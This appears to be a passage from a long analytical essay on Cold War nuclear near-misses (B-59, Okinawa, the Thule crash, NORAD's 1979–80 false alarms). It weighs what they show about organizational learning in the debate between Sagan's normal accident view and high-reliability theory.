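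Ketov was not aboard B-59, and the three crew members whose accounts broadly support his were not on the tower when Savitsky and Arkhipov spoke. A journalist published the story in 1995, relying on Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit. By then Arkhipov was the only living eyewitness to the exchange, and he was reluctant to discuss it. In a 1997 talk, he described low-flying planes and more than 300 cannon shells, and said that the commander could have dived instinctively and assumed that war had begun. He presented that reaction as hypothetical and did not mention any order about a nuclear torpedo or his own part in stopping one. He was angry with the journalist, whom he accused of trying to discredit the Soviet armed forces.

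The National Security Archive reasonably reads Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation, since an officer who thought the whole story false could have said so. But he spoke only of a hypothetical dive, not the order that Ketov described. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 describes American harassment at length, and even a torpedo supposedly fired at another submarine, but no incident aboard B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. American deck logs confirm when and where B-59 surfaced, but the ships' crews could not know what its captain was saying.

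The accounts from the tower describe a frightened captain, a blocked stairway and a colleague who looked at the lights for a few seconds longer. They do not support the popular version, which Arms Control Wonk repeated in 2010, that three officers voted on firing the torpedo and Arkhipov cast the vote against. Savitsky probably gave some order to use the torpedo, but it is uncertain how close the crew came to carrying it out.

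If Ketov is right, the episode supports both theories. The Americans intended their signals to be harmless, but the signals nearly provoked the attack they were meant to avoid. Arkhipov provided a second pair of eyes, as crew members do for each other on a carrier deck, and at that moment he knew more than the captain did. But he happened to be travelling on B-59. The navy had not put him there to check the captain's decisions about nuclear weapons, and he was not aboard the other three submarines.

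### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

In 2015, John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, said that his crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa had received an order on 28 October 1962 to launch nuclear missiles. The island certainly had the weapons by then. The Nautilus Institute's *Seconds Away from Midnight* recounts that eight Mace cruise missiles went to the first site, at Bolo Point, early that year.

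According to Bordne, a coded order came by radio from Kadena Air Base a few hours into the night shift, and the crew's checks confirmed it. The captain, William Bassett, then opened his pouch and found that only one of the crew's four missiles had a target in the Soviet Union. He and his men could not see why they should attack other countries. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead anyway, so Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to stop him. Bordne suggested that the major at Kadena might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or withdraw the order, and the major withdrew it within seconds.

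*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* describes how the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported the story that March, with a second, anonymous veteran as confirmation. A reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes found that man for *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. The veteran had been on Bordne's crew, but he was in the power room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

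Six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites disputed the story. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, had been on a team that checked the launch crews' work, and argued that such a mistake would have brought the checkers in at once. Another, Dave Cooper, said that Bordne could not have known the targets. Two veterans Kyodo had interviewed also doubted the story, and one had told the reporter not to publish it. Bassett is dead, and the newspaper could not find any other officer who had been on duty. Bordne replied that his critics were jealous or had not been on duty, and that he alone had clearance to discuss the event.

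Air Force historians found no record of the Okinawa incident Bordne described. Sagan told Stars and Stripes that a mention in the squadron's history would be strong confirmation, but that its absence would not be strong evidence against Bordne, "since embarrassing events are sometimes covered up". The Malmstrom and Moorestown cases make that caution reasonable. But Sagan could check the official reports of the radar warnings against log books and unit histories, whereas the Okinawa claim still rests on Bordne's memory, and the only person said to confirm it does not.

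## The Thule bomber crash of 1968 and the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980

Two later episodes are much better documented. In 1968, a bomber monitoring a radar station crashed near it, and in 1979 and 1980 NORAD's computers sent out false reports of Soviet missile attacks. Both episodes involved flights or equipment that the military had added to make its attack warnings more reliable.

### The bomber over Thule

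The radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, would have been among the first to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, so an attacker might have destroyed it first. American officers could therefore have mistaken a loss of contact caused by a broken cable for the start of a war. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a B-52 circling 35,000 feet above the base so that its crew could find out whether a loss of contact meant a technical fault or a nuclear attack. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) adds that this plane carried hydrogen bombs like the other bombers on airborne alert, although it did not need them to monitor the radar.

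The arrangement worked in November 1961, when SAC's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, SAC alerted all its bases in the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines. SAC then radioed the bomber near Thule, whose crew checked with the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Several telephone and telegraph routes linked SAC to NORAD, but all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The bomber could show that the alarm was false because it did not depend on that station.

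On 21 January 1968, the crew of the B-52 over Thule complained of the cold about six hours into their flight, and a fire later broke out on board. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing B-52G-100-BW Stratofortress 58-0188* records that the plane crashed 7.5 miles west of the base and that one of the seven men aboard died. The conventional explosives in the four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

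In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan asked what officers in the United States would have seen if the plane had come down on the base instead. His scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. The crash destroys the radar or its communications, so Thule goes silent, as it would after a surprise attack.
2. Officers call the B-52 to find out what has happened, but nobody answers, because the B-52 is what hit the base.
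3. They turn to the bomb alarm, a separate system of sensors that was supposed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion, and it too indicates an attack.

Officers would have mistaken the effects of one accident for three independent signs of an attack. The bomber would have caused the kind of false warning that SAC had put it there to prevent.

The plane's mission, its bombs and the crash site are documented. Everything in the list is conjecture, though the first two steps would follow almost automatically from a direct hit. At 400 miles an hour, the plane would have covered the 7.5 miles to the base in little more than a minute, and it was far more likely than a passing plane to hit the base because its crew had orders to circle there. The third step is weaker, because the bomb alarm would have indicated an explosion only if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear yield or the alarm had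 malfunctioned. Officers could also have checked the over-the-horizon radars that the United States had by the mid-to-late 1960s, which could detect missile launches within five to seven minutes and would have shown none.

A second-hand story would confirm part of the conjecture, but it is probably wrong. J. Jason Wentworth wrote to a Cold War history website that a late friend of his had worked in Thule's cable building in 1968. He says the bomber hit the bomb alarm's cable and SAC believed for some time that a nuclear weapon had struck the base. But he also says the plane narrowly missed the cable building, which is hard to reconcile with a crash 7.5 miles away. He takes a seventh body as proof that someone had come along for a joyride, but the plane carried seven men, six of whom survived.

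Sagan therefore found a real flaw in the design, but the crash did not bring anyone close to war. Judged only by what happened, the bomber helped in 1961 and caused no false warning in 1968. The flaw was also easy to fix. By December 1969 the planes that watched Thule carried no nuclear weapons and kept out of Greenland's airspace. This supports the engineers who say designers can often remove a safeguard's hazard and keep its benefit.

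### Four threat assessment conferences

Hart and Goldwater counted thousands of missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and only four led to a threat assessment conference.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had been "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he thought he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

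In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches from there were not unusual, but that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Faults inside the warning system caused the other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Such faults were rare, but they led to half of the most serious alarms.

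### Exercise data on the live display

In November 1979 NORAD was using the computers that handled its live warnings to test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. On 9 November some of the simulated attack appeared on the regular warning display and on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure. In a letter that the Archive has published, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, left open whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

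The screens showed about 1,400 missiles. NORAD sent up ten fighters from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Bomber crews boarded their planes. Missile crews also went on alert, but accounts differ on the alert level. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites the *New York Times* for a "low level alert", while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that the crews went on the highest alert.

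NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Radar crews told them they saw no attack, and the satellites did not confirm one. The alarm lasted six minutes according to accounts based on press reports, and eight according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes the officers' readiness to doubt the warning partly to the absence of a crisis.

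### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to confirm that their lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a small computer that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Its output went only to the other posts. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and never showed an attack.

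Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, which explains most of the false numbers but not all of them. The alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and the Pentagon showed 6 on 6 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that neither figure contains a 2, the digit the faulty chip was thought to insert. NORAD also could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

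| Date | Missiles displayed | Response | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 | Bomber and missile crews went on alert; ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | 6 to 8 minutes |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 at SAC, 9,000 at the alternate post | None | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 at SAC; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | Bomber and tanker crews started engines; one command aircraft took off | 33 minutes |
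| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon, 2,020 at the alternate post | Bomber and tanker crews started engines | 17 minutes |

The alarm of 3 June began at about 2.25 a.m. Washington time, when SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered the crews to their aircraft. NORAD told SAC that no sensor had detected anything. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. At 2.31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until 2.37, when it displayed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

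Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and did not build up as they would in an attack. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2.49. According to the senators, this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours, although NORAD had already judged the warning false. The conference ended at 2.57, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

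NORAD then installed a program that was supposed to recognize the error and ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, the program did not catch it, and SAC again had its crews start their engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning in less than four minutes, but SAC waited about another 13 minutes before standing down. GAO later wrote that this alarm too had led to a threat assessment conference, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, puts the response below that level.

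### How close the false warnings came

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, reassured the president that duty officers had known from the beginning that the June warnings were probably false, because the same boards that displayed the computer's output also showed that the sensors had detected nothing. A week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that officers had recognized the error within two or three minutes and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step. He added that the precautions fell far short of the old airborne alert. The comparison is fair, because a bomber with its engines running on the ground is less dangerous than an armed one circling over a radar station. Warrior Maven, a defense website, similarly argued that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", since no one had ever called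 a missile attack conference.

The timing weakens this reading somewhat. Two or three minutes is about half the time Odom thought he had left after the Mount Hebo warning. Once officers knew that the June data were false, they still took half an hour to end the first alarm, about as long as a land-based missile takes to arrive. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that officers kept following their checklists because no item let them distrust the display. SAC's controller had direct data from the satellites and submarine-warning radars, and these independent sensors exposed the error, but they did not prevent the response because his instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of attack.

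In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later directed the CIA, recalled Brzezinski telling him that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and to check that SAC was getting its planes into the air. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 in its 2012 posting, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour of the call and the repeated 2s in the missile counts fit June. Gates's explanation, that someone had loaded an exercise tape, fits November, so he or Brzezinski may have merged two events.

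If the story is right in outline, the White House took the false warning more seriously than the command posts did. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see that the sensors showed no attack, while Brzezinski, who had more authority, had only the numbers he was given by telephone.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan thought that officers might have sent the bombers into the air or done something worse if one of the false alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations. The training launch in March shows that a false alarm could have coincided with a missile test. Blair saw another danger in the option, adopted by war planners in the late 1970s, to launch American missiles before Soviet ones had landed, because it left less time to confirm a warning.

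The causes of the false warnings also support Sagan's claim that safeguards can create new dangers. In November the false attack came from a test of the system, and in June it came from a message that NORAD sent to check its communication lines. The error came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to find its cause. But redundancy also exposed the false data, because the satellites and radars did not rely on the computer that had failed.

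Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, failing to respond properly to a real attack. After the alarm of 3 June they noticed "an air of confusion" and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come before it. Brown told Carter he did not want repeated false alarms to lead officers to ignore a real one.

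## What the military recorded, whom it blamed and what it changed

Brown's warning to Carter that some other malfunction might cause another false alert was unusually frank. Sagan wanted to know how often such frank warnings were put on record and what the military did about them. Counting near-misses would not settle the dispute between the two theories, because every near-miss shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. The more of them a historian finds, the more often the safeguards seem to have worked. UNESP's *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides on Sagan's book, describes this problem as a catch-22. What people did afterwards is easier to judge.

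Sagan also considered nuclear weapons a hard test for normal accident theory, because there had been no accidental war or nuclear detonation, American leaders badly wanted to prevent one, and military discipline ought to help. Evidence that people learned poorly even there would support the theory more than the same evidence from a careless chemical company. He concluded that they had learned poorly. In a sentence quoted in slides on the sharing site Sambuz, he wrote that accidents are damaging enough to make learning very important, but that "the politics of blame" make it very difficult.

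### Blame on a tape and a chip

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, blamed the November 1979 false alert on a wrong tape, which implied that NORAD only had to correct one careless person. They did not report that NORAD had been refused a test computer, which was why a simulated attack was anywhere near the live display. Within three weeks, the State Department told NATO allies in a secret cable that no operator had made an error.

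In June 1980 the blame fell on a computer chip. The National Security Archive gives the *New York Times* headline as "Missile Alerts Traced to 46¢ Item". A chip that writes the wrong digit is harmless in most equipment, but this one could send bomber crews to their aircraft because NORAD's line check looked like an attack warning, nothing checked it for errors, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) alerted its crews on any indication of attack.

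The Pentagon's own explanation named "faulty message design" as well as the chip, and GAO attributed the false warnings to procedural errors and software design. But the simpler explanation persisted, and when GAO's witness returned to Congress in 1985, he too said that the problems had been a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures.

Sagan thought defence officials had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof", and blamed chips and individuals to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. That is too harsh on Brown, who told the president to expect more false alerts, although he relied on "human safeguards" to catch them. The habit is also not unique to the military. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines, lists analyses that "stop at direct causes" among the common symptoms of an organization that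 fails to learn.

### Why a crew might keep quiet

Selective reporting means leaving out, softening or not passing on facts that would embarrass the reporter. It seems to explain part of the 1962 record, such as why the false warnings are missing from the after-action reports. People can report selectively without being unusually dishonest, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a crew makes a harmless mistake that only they know about. If they report it, there is an 80 per cent chance that their commander will take them off alert duty, a loss they count as 10 points, so their expected loss is 8 points. If they say nothing, there is a 5 per cent chance that an inspector will find out and the punishment will be five times as heavy, or 50 points, so their expected loss is only 2.5 points. To make reporting the better choice for the crew, the service would have to raise the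 chance of discovery above 16 per cent or cut the chance of punishing an honest report below 25 per cent.

Most crews also care about other people's safety. If a report would lower the chance of a terrible accident by one in a thousand, and the service counts that accident as a loss of a million points, the report is worth 1,000 points to the service. A crew that gave the service's losses 1 per cent of the weight of its own would value the report at 10 points and send it in. But a crew that sees only its own equipment will probably think it has made an ordinary slip and not realize how much its report is worth. Compartmentalization therefore discourages even conscientious people from reporting.

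The crew's commander then also has to choose whether to pass on an embarrassing report, and so does his own commander. If a crew, a squadron, a wing and a command each pass on seven in ten such reports, headquarters receives about one in four, and the record it sees looks better than the true one.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for nuclear units. But pilots and controllers reported candidly once NASA's reporting programme gave them immunity, which at least suggests that the mechanism is real. Little makes a related point in *High reliability organizations*, calling it "a pre-catastrophe situation" when an organization discourages its middle managers from raising concerns.

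Fear does not explain every gap in the record. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no records of circuit faults before June 1980. No one would have got into trouble over a faulty circuit, but there was no routine for writing such faults down. Zegart notes that standard forms and reporting procedures help managers do a task the same way each time, but also leave out information that does not fit the form.

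### Histories with the accidents missing

A command's historian works largely from the reports that reached headquarters, so anything those reports leave out will be missing from the history too, even if nobody lied. Later officers may then rely on the history because the people who remember the event have retired.

SAC's 1991 history, which claims that alert operations ran "without incident" until 1966, is the clearest example of such an omission. The publisher's description of Sagan's book, reproduced by the bookseller Lex Books, goes further, saying that B-52s crashed with thermonuclear weapons aboard and then "vanish from the official histories". That description is advertising copy, but the SAC passage is consistent with it.

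Two official accounts of the false warnings were incomplete or wrong about aircraft movements. NORAD's talking points of July 1980 give a chronology of the June alarms but omit the president's emergency command aircraft, which taxied into position for takeoff on June 3. The State Department's cable to NATO allies was accurate about the operator but said that fighters had taken off in November because of an earlier alert. Sagan found that there had been no earlier alert. The error, which may well have been an honest one, made the takeoffs look like routine activity instead of a response to false data.

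The Pentagon's public list of accidents has 32 entries for 1950 to 1980. Bruce Blair (2014), reviewing *Command and Control*, mentions a document Schlosser obtained that lists at least 1,200 nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. The first figure counts accidents and the second counts weapons, many of them in minor mishaps, so the gap does not prove a cover-up. But it does mean that the public list left out nearly all the small events outsiders could have learned from.

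### Money, rival commands and the wish to stay on alert

Even an organization that understands a problem may not fix it if an influential group would lose something as a result. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to standardize the computers in the military's worldwide command system. NORAD concluded that the standard machines would be inadequate for its work, and GAO says NORAD turned out to be right. GAO recommended an exemption before the June alarms and was still recommending one in May 1981.

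Senator Hart visited NORAD after the November alarm to find out what was wrong. In a message to the Pentagon, NORAD's briefers said they had avoided discussing the connection between its computers and the worldwide system. They were frank about other things, including the rejected request for the test computer. Congress's own auditors at GAO had already reported on the connection to the worldwide system, and the National Security Archive suspects that their criticism was why the briefers avoided the subject.

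The best-documented rivalry in the warning system was among Air Force commands, although Sagan's theory would lead one to expect rivalry between the services. The office running NORAD's computer programme was in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the office or its manager to move to Colorado. Eight contractors worked under four contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. Senators Hart and Goldwater criticized the fragmentation of the warning mission. They traced it partly to pressure to cut NORAD's American headquarters, much of which came from Congress, so outside control had contributed to the problem.

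The wish to keep forces on alert is clearest in the armed flights, which SAC continued after the crashes at Goldsboro in 1961 and in Spain in 1966.

Washington also had a diplomatic reason not to admit faults. NATO was debating whether to accept new American nuclear weapons in Europe, and Washington did not want Moscow to be able to cast doubt on its control of the weapons it already had. On 14 November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that the forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, objected to the tone and wrote in a top secret memo that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence"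 and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Causes that nobody could settle

NORAD investigated the November alarm for four months through a board similar to those that investigate aircraft crashes, which ran its last test on 14 February 1980. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, Hartinger left the cause open but assured the Air Force's chief of staff that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition". Such safeguards can only block the routes that people know about, and eleven weeks after the letter, false data reached the command posts by another route.

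The inquiry into the June alarms was also thorough. Analyses by Texas Instruments, a laboratory in Boulder, Ford Aerospace and the Air Force Academy ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, but Ford's engineers still concluded that the chip was to blame. The chip did not fail again in testing, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence in Brown's memorandum that reported this. The official in charge of the search had told Brown in June that his engineers were not completely certain. Hart and Goldwater's public report in October attributed the alarms to the faulty chip without mentioning this doubt. An audit of more than 400 circuits found previously uncorrected wiring errors.

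When a cause is uncertain, people can choose the explanation that suits them. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as machines for payroll and leave records, and that an upgrade typically took five to seven years. They wanted an exemption from the rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false warnings, and instead blamed fragmented management and the standard computers. That was the answer Jack Brooks would have wanted, since he was the congressman who had requested the review and the purchasing law bears his name. His request probably did not shape the answer, though, because GAO had made the same diagnosis in 1978, before the false alarms.

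### Who was able to correct the record

Secrecy reduces the chance of discovery, the number that mattered most in the crew example. According to the National Security Archive, the public did not know about the false alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012. The Air Force had still not released NORAD's full report on the November alarm at that point. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), the website that reconstructed the June alarms, notes that Sagan wrote without documents that have since become public.

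The events that got an outside inquiry were the ones that leaked. The press reported the November 1979 alarm within days, and Hart visited NORAD before Christmas. The *Washington Post* reported the alarm of 3 June 1980 three days later, and by 20 June the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for an investigation. No comparable inquiry followed the false warnings or the Malmstrom affair of 1962, which hardly anyone outside the military knew about for many years. The comparison is loose, because the later alarms were also larger and Congress may have been more willing to challenge the military by then.

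Sources told the *New York Times* that the November warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive thinks this was misleading, because Brzezinski had received his call in the middle of the night. But if the call came in June, as Kimball believes, the sources may have told the truth.

### What changed, and at whose insistence

The military did change things after most of these events.

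| Event | What changed | Who acted | How far the remedy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test missile on the Moorestown radar, October 1962 | Florida gave notice of its test launches | Air Defense Command, within a day | Test launches only |
| Sabotage alarm at Duluth, October 1962 | New klaxon system | The Air Force | One base |
| Thule crash, January 1968 | Bombers stopped flying armed on airborne alert | The Air Force or its superiors, after earlier crashes had not been enough | The whole practice |
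| False attack, November 1979 | Separate centre for testing software | NORAD had asked before, and the money came after the alarm | All software tests |
| False attacks, June 1980 | Error checks, a new line-check message and new instructions at SAC | NORAD and outside engineers, with the Senate watching | Most errors in outgoing messages, whatever their cause |

The end of airborne alert is the strongest evidence that SAC could learn a general lesson, because it removed a whole class of accidents. Officials later gave a different reason for ending it. Briefing notes from 1980, published by the National Security Archive, say that SAC had kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s but that the warning system was now "good enough" to give them time to take off. The notes were meant to help officials answer questions about that system's false alerts. The improved warning system cannot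 explain much of the timing, since the United States was still preparing to deploy its infrared warning satellites at the end of the 1960s. The crash probably mattered more than the notes suggest. But SAC ended airborne alert only after repeated crashes, and it kept loaded bombers on the ground for another 23 years.

The separate test centre fits neither theory neatly. The engineers at NORAD had understood the danger before the accident, but the institution overruled them. After the accident, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the centre began operating on 29 September 1980.

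In the meantime NORAD made a related mistake by leaving the suspect equipment connected to the other command posts while it tried to reproduce the fault of 3 June. It switched to its standby computer only after the second alarm. An intermittent fault is hard to find without letting it happen, and the test centre was not ready. But seven months earlier a test on the live system had led to a false attack warning, and NORAD had applied that lesson only to new software, not to its own search for faults.

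The remedies after June were better. NORAD added programs that tracked each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. It also installed a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning was sent. The line-check message no longer had spaces for numbers of missiles. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. All of these measures would work even if the chip had not been at fault. The commands had also learned something from November, since NORAD launched no fighters in June.

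NORAD designed most of these changes itself, with specialists from government and industry, which gives high-reliability theory some support. It is hard to say how much the Senate's inquiry hastened the work. Outside warnings alone had achieved little. GAO issued three reports on NORAD's warning system between September 1978 and March 1980, but in 1981 the system still lacked the overall plan and independent electrical power that GAO had said it needed.

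The urgency faded afterwards. James Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents in organizations, wrote that a bad accident can produce dramatic conversions to the "safety faith" but that these are too often short-lived. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the repairs cost over $16 million and that the general situation was similar to that of 1981. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, an abstract of the same testimony, adds that the system still used incompatible computers, that the command centre would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November, and that false events were still occurring.

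But false events matter less if nobody acts on them. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures. If his information was complete, which secrecy makes uncertain, the new instructions at SAC had done more good than any repair to the computers.

### Scoring the predictions about learning

The record allows a verdict on each of normal accident theory's four predictions about learning.

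- **Denying responsibility:** a partial success for normal accident theory. The tape and the chip took the public blame, but Hartinger and Brown admitted their doubts in secret letters.
- **Reporting badly:** a clear success for 1962. In 1979 and 1980 the main fault was that nobody had kept records at all.
- **Rewriting history:** a success, with the reservation that most of the known cases are omissions and few of them show intent.
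- **Learning little:** a success for 1962, when the remedies were quick but narrow. It is mostly wrong about 1980, and wrong about the end of airborne alert, although that lesson came late.

Normal accident theory therefore did better on what people wrote and whom they blamed. The two theories were more evenly matched on what people changed, and the broader remedies mostly followed events the public had heard about.

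High-reliability theory, which expects people to learn from simulations too, did worst there. Seventeen years after the test tape at Moorestown, simulated attack data again reached officers as a real warning, this time from NORAD's own computers. The official after-action reports on the Cuban crisis had left out the first case, so an engineer could not have learned of it from them.

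## How high-reliability researchers answered Sagan

The Berkeley researchers did not accept that Sagan had tested their views. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published four articles about *The Limits of Safety*. La Porte's was *A Strawman Speaks Up*. Perrow's, *The limits of safety: the enhancement of a theory of accidents* (reprinted 2006), treated the book as an improvement on his own theory. La Porte and Rochlin replied in *A Rejoinder to Perrow*, and Sagan closed the exchange with *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*. Bourrier describes the dispute mostly from the Berkeley side, in an essay she wrote partly as a tribute to La Porte.

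### Whether Sagan attacked a straw man

In Bourrier's account, La Porte said his group's work could be seen as a follow-up to Perrow's and denied that the two competed. The group had described a few rare organizations and asked how they avoided failures that everyone expected. It had no theory predicting that an organization would be safe, and its question did not imply that failures never happen.

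The two positions can both be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary organization running a dangerous technology has a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, and an excellent organization once in 1,000 years. Over 50 years, their chances of a catastrophe would be about 39 per cent and 5 per cent. Perrow would be right that neither organization can reduce the chance to zero, and the Berkeley researchers would be right that the difference is worth studying.

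Their early writing partly supports La Porte. In the abstract of their 1987 article, Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the idea that accidents in such systems are "normal" is as well grounded in experience as in theory. Rochlin was also worried about the name "high-reliability organization" in 1993, before the exchange began. He called the choice "both necessary and unfortunate", because it suggested that the group had measured these organizations against a fixed standard of performance. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

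But the rivalry began before Sagan wrote about it. Bourrier finds that the group discussed Perrow's arguments in its own papers and was determined to build a different framework. In 1988 Roberts wrote that Perrow looked at organizations from an engineer's point of view, which was a criticism coming from an organizational psychologist. The group also hoped to find general principles for designing hazardous organizations, including ones that regulators could inspect easily, so it must have thought that such principles would make some difference beyond the organizations it studied.

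Leveson and colleagues, who criticize both sides, understood the Berkeley work much as Sagan did. They call it an "optimistic rejoinder" to Perrow and write that its researchers thought the right behaviour and attitudes would let organizations avoid system accidents. Sagan did acknowledge, in the passage that *High reliability organizations* quotes, that these theorists did not think people perfectly rational.

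Sagan was less fair in turning the Berkeley researchers' descriptions into predictions. They had written that leaders in the organizations they visited put safety first. Sagan treated this as a general expectation about hazardous organizations, then found that nuclear commands did not meet it. La Porte could accept all of Sagan's findings about the Strategic Air Command and still believe his own account of aircraft carriers.

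Even so, powerful people did hold the optimistic view. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because they counted four separate mechanisms on each weapon. Whatever La Porte thought, defence officials trusted discipline, training and backups, and Sagan's evidence counts against that trust.

### Who counts as a high-reliability organization

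La Porte's defence depends on saying in advance which organizations his group's findings cover. Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which Roberts lists, identify these organizations mainly by the demands on them, with little reference to their accident records. Such an organization must stay reliable to be allowed to continue, and must also perform at a high level. It cannot easily trade some safety for more capacity. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error would leave no chance to try again.

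American nuclear forces meet some of these criteria and fail others. Nobody wanted to learn about accidental detonations by trial and error. But the Navy traded safety for capacity when it rejected the less sensitive explosive for its submarine warheads, and secrecy kept the public from noticing when standards slipped. A Berkeley researcher could therefore say that, by Rochlin's criteria, these forces were never a high-reliability organization and Sagan tested the theory on the wrong case.

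That answer is reasonable, but it means the Berkeley findings offer no assurance about nuclear weapons, which are among the most dangerous things any organization handles. It can also become an excuse, because if researchers drop an organization from the category whenever it behaves badly, no bad behaviour can count against their findings.

Perrow had the same difficulty with his chart of complex and tightly coupled systems. In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, which Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme he had built by examining many systems, and said someone would have to test it on systems he had left out.

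### Visitors and archives

Perrow did not accept La Porte's offer to treat the Berkeley work as an extension of his own. According to Bourrier, Perrow also questioned whether the researchers had stayed objective after spending so much time with the people they studied. Anthropologists call it "going native" when a visitor comes to see things as the hosts do.

The charge of capture has some merit, since the group reported that everyone on a carrier agreed about safety even though its own evidence showed that money sometimes came first. People in a proud organization may well say that they all put safety first, and visitors who like them may repeat it. But captured observers would probably not have published the contrary evidence in the Navy's own journal, as this group did.

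Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong. Those documents contain little about the days when someone caught the error. A historian who reads only accident files and a sociologist who sees only a well-run ship could both describe the same Navy accurately and still form opposite impressions of it.

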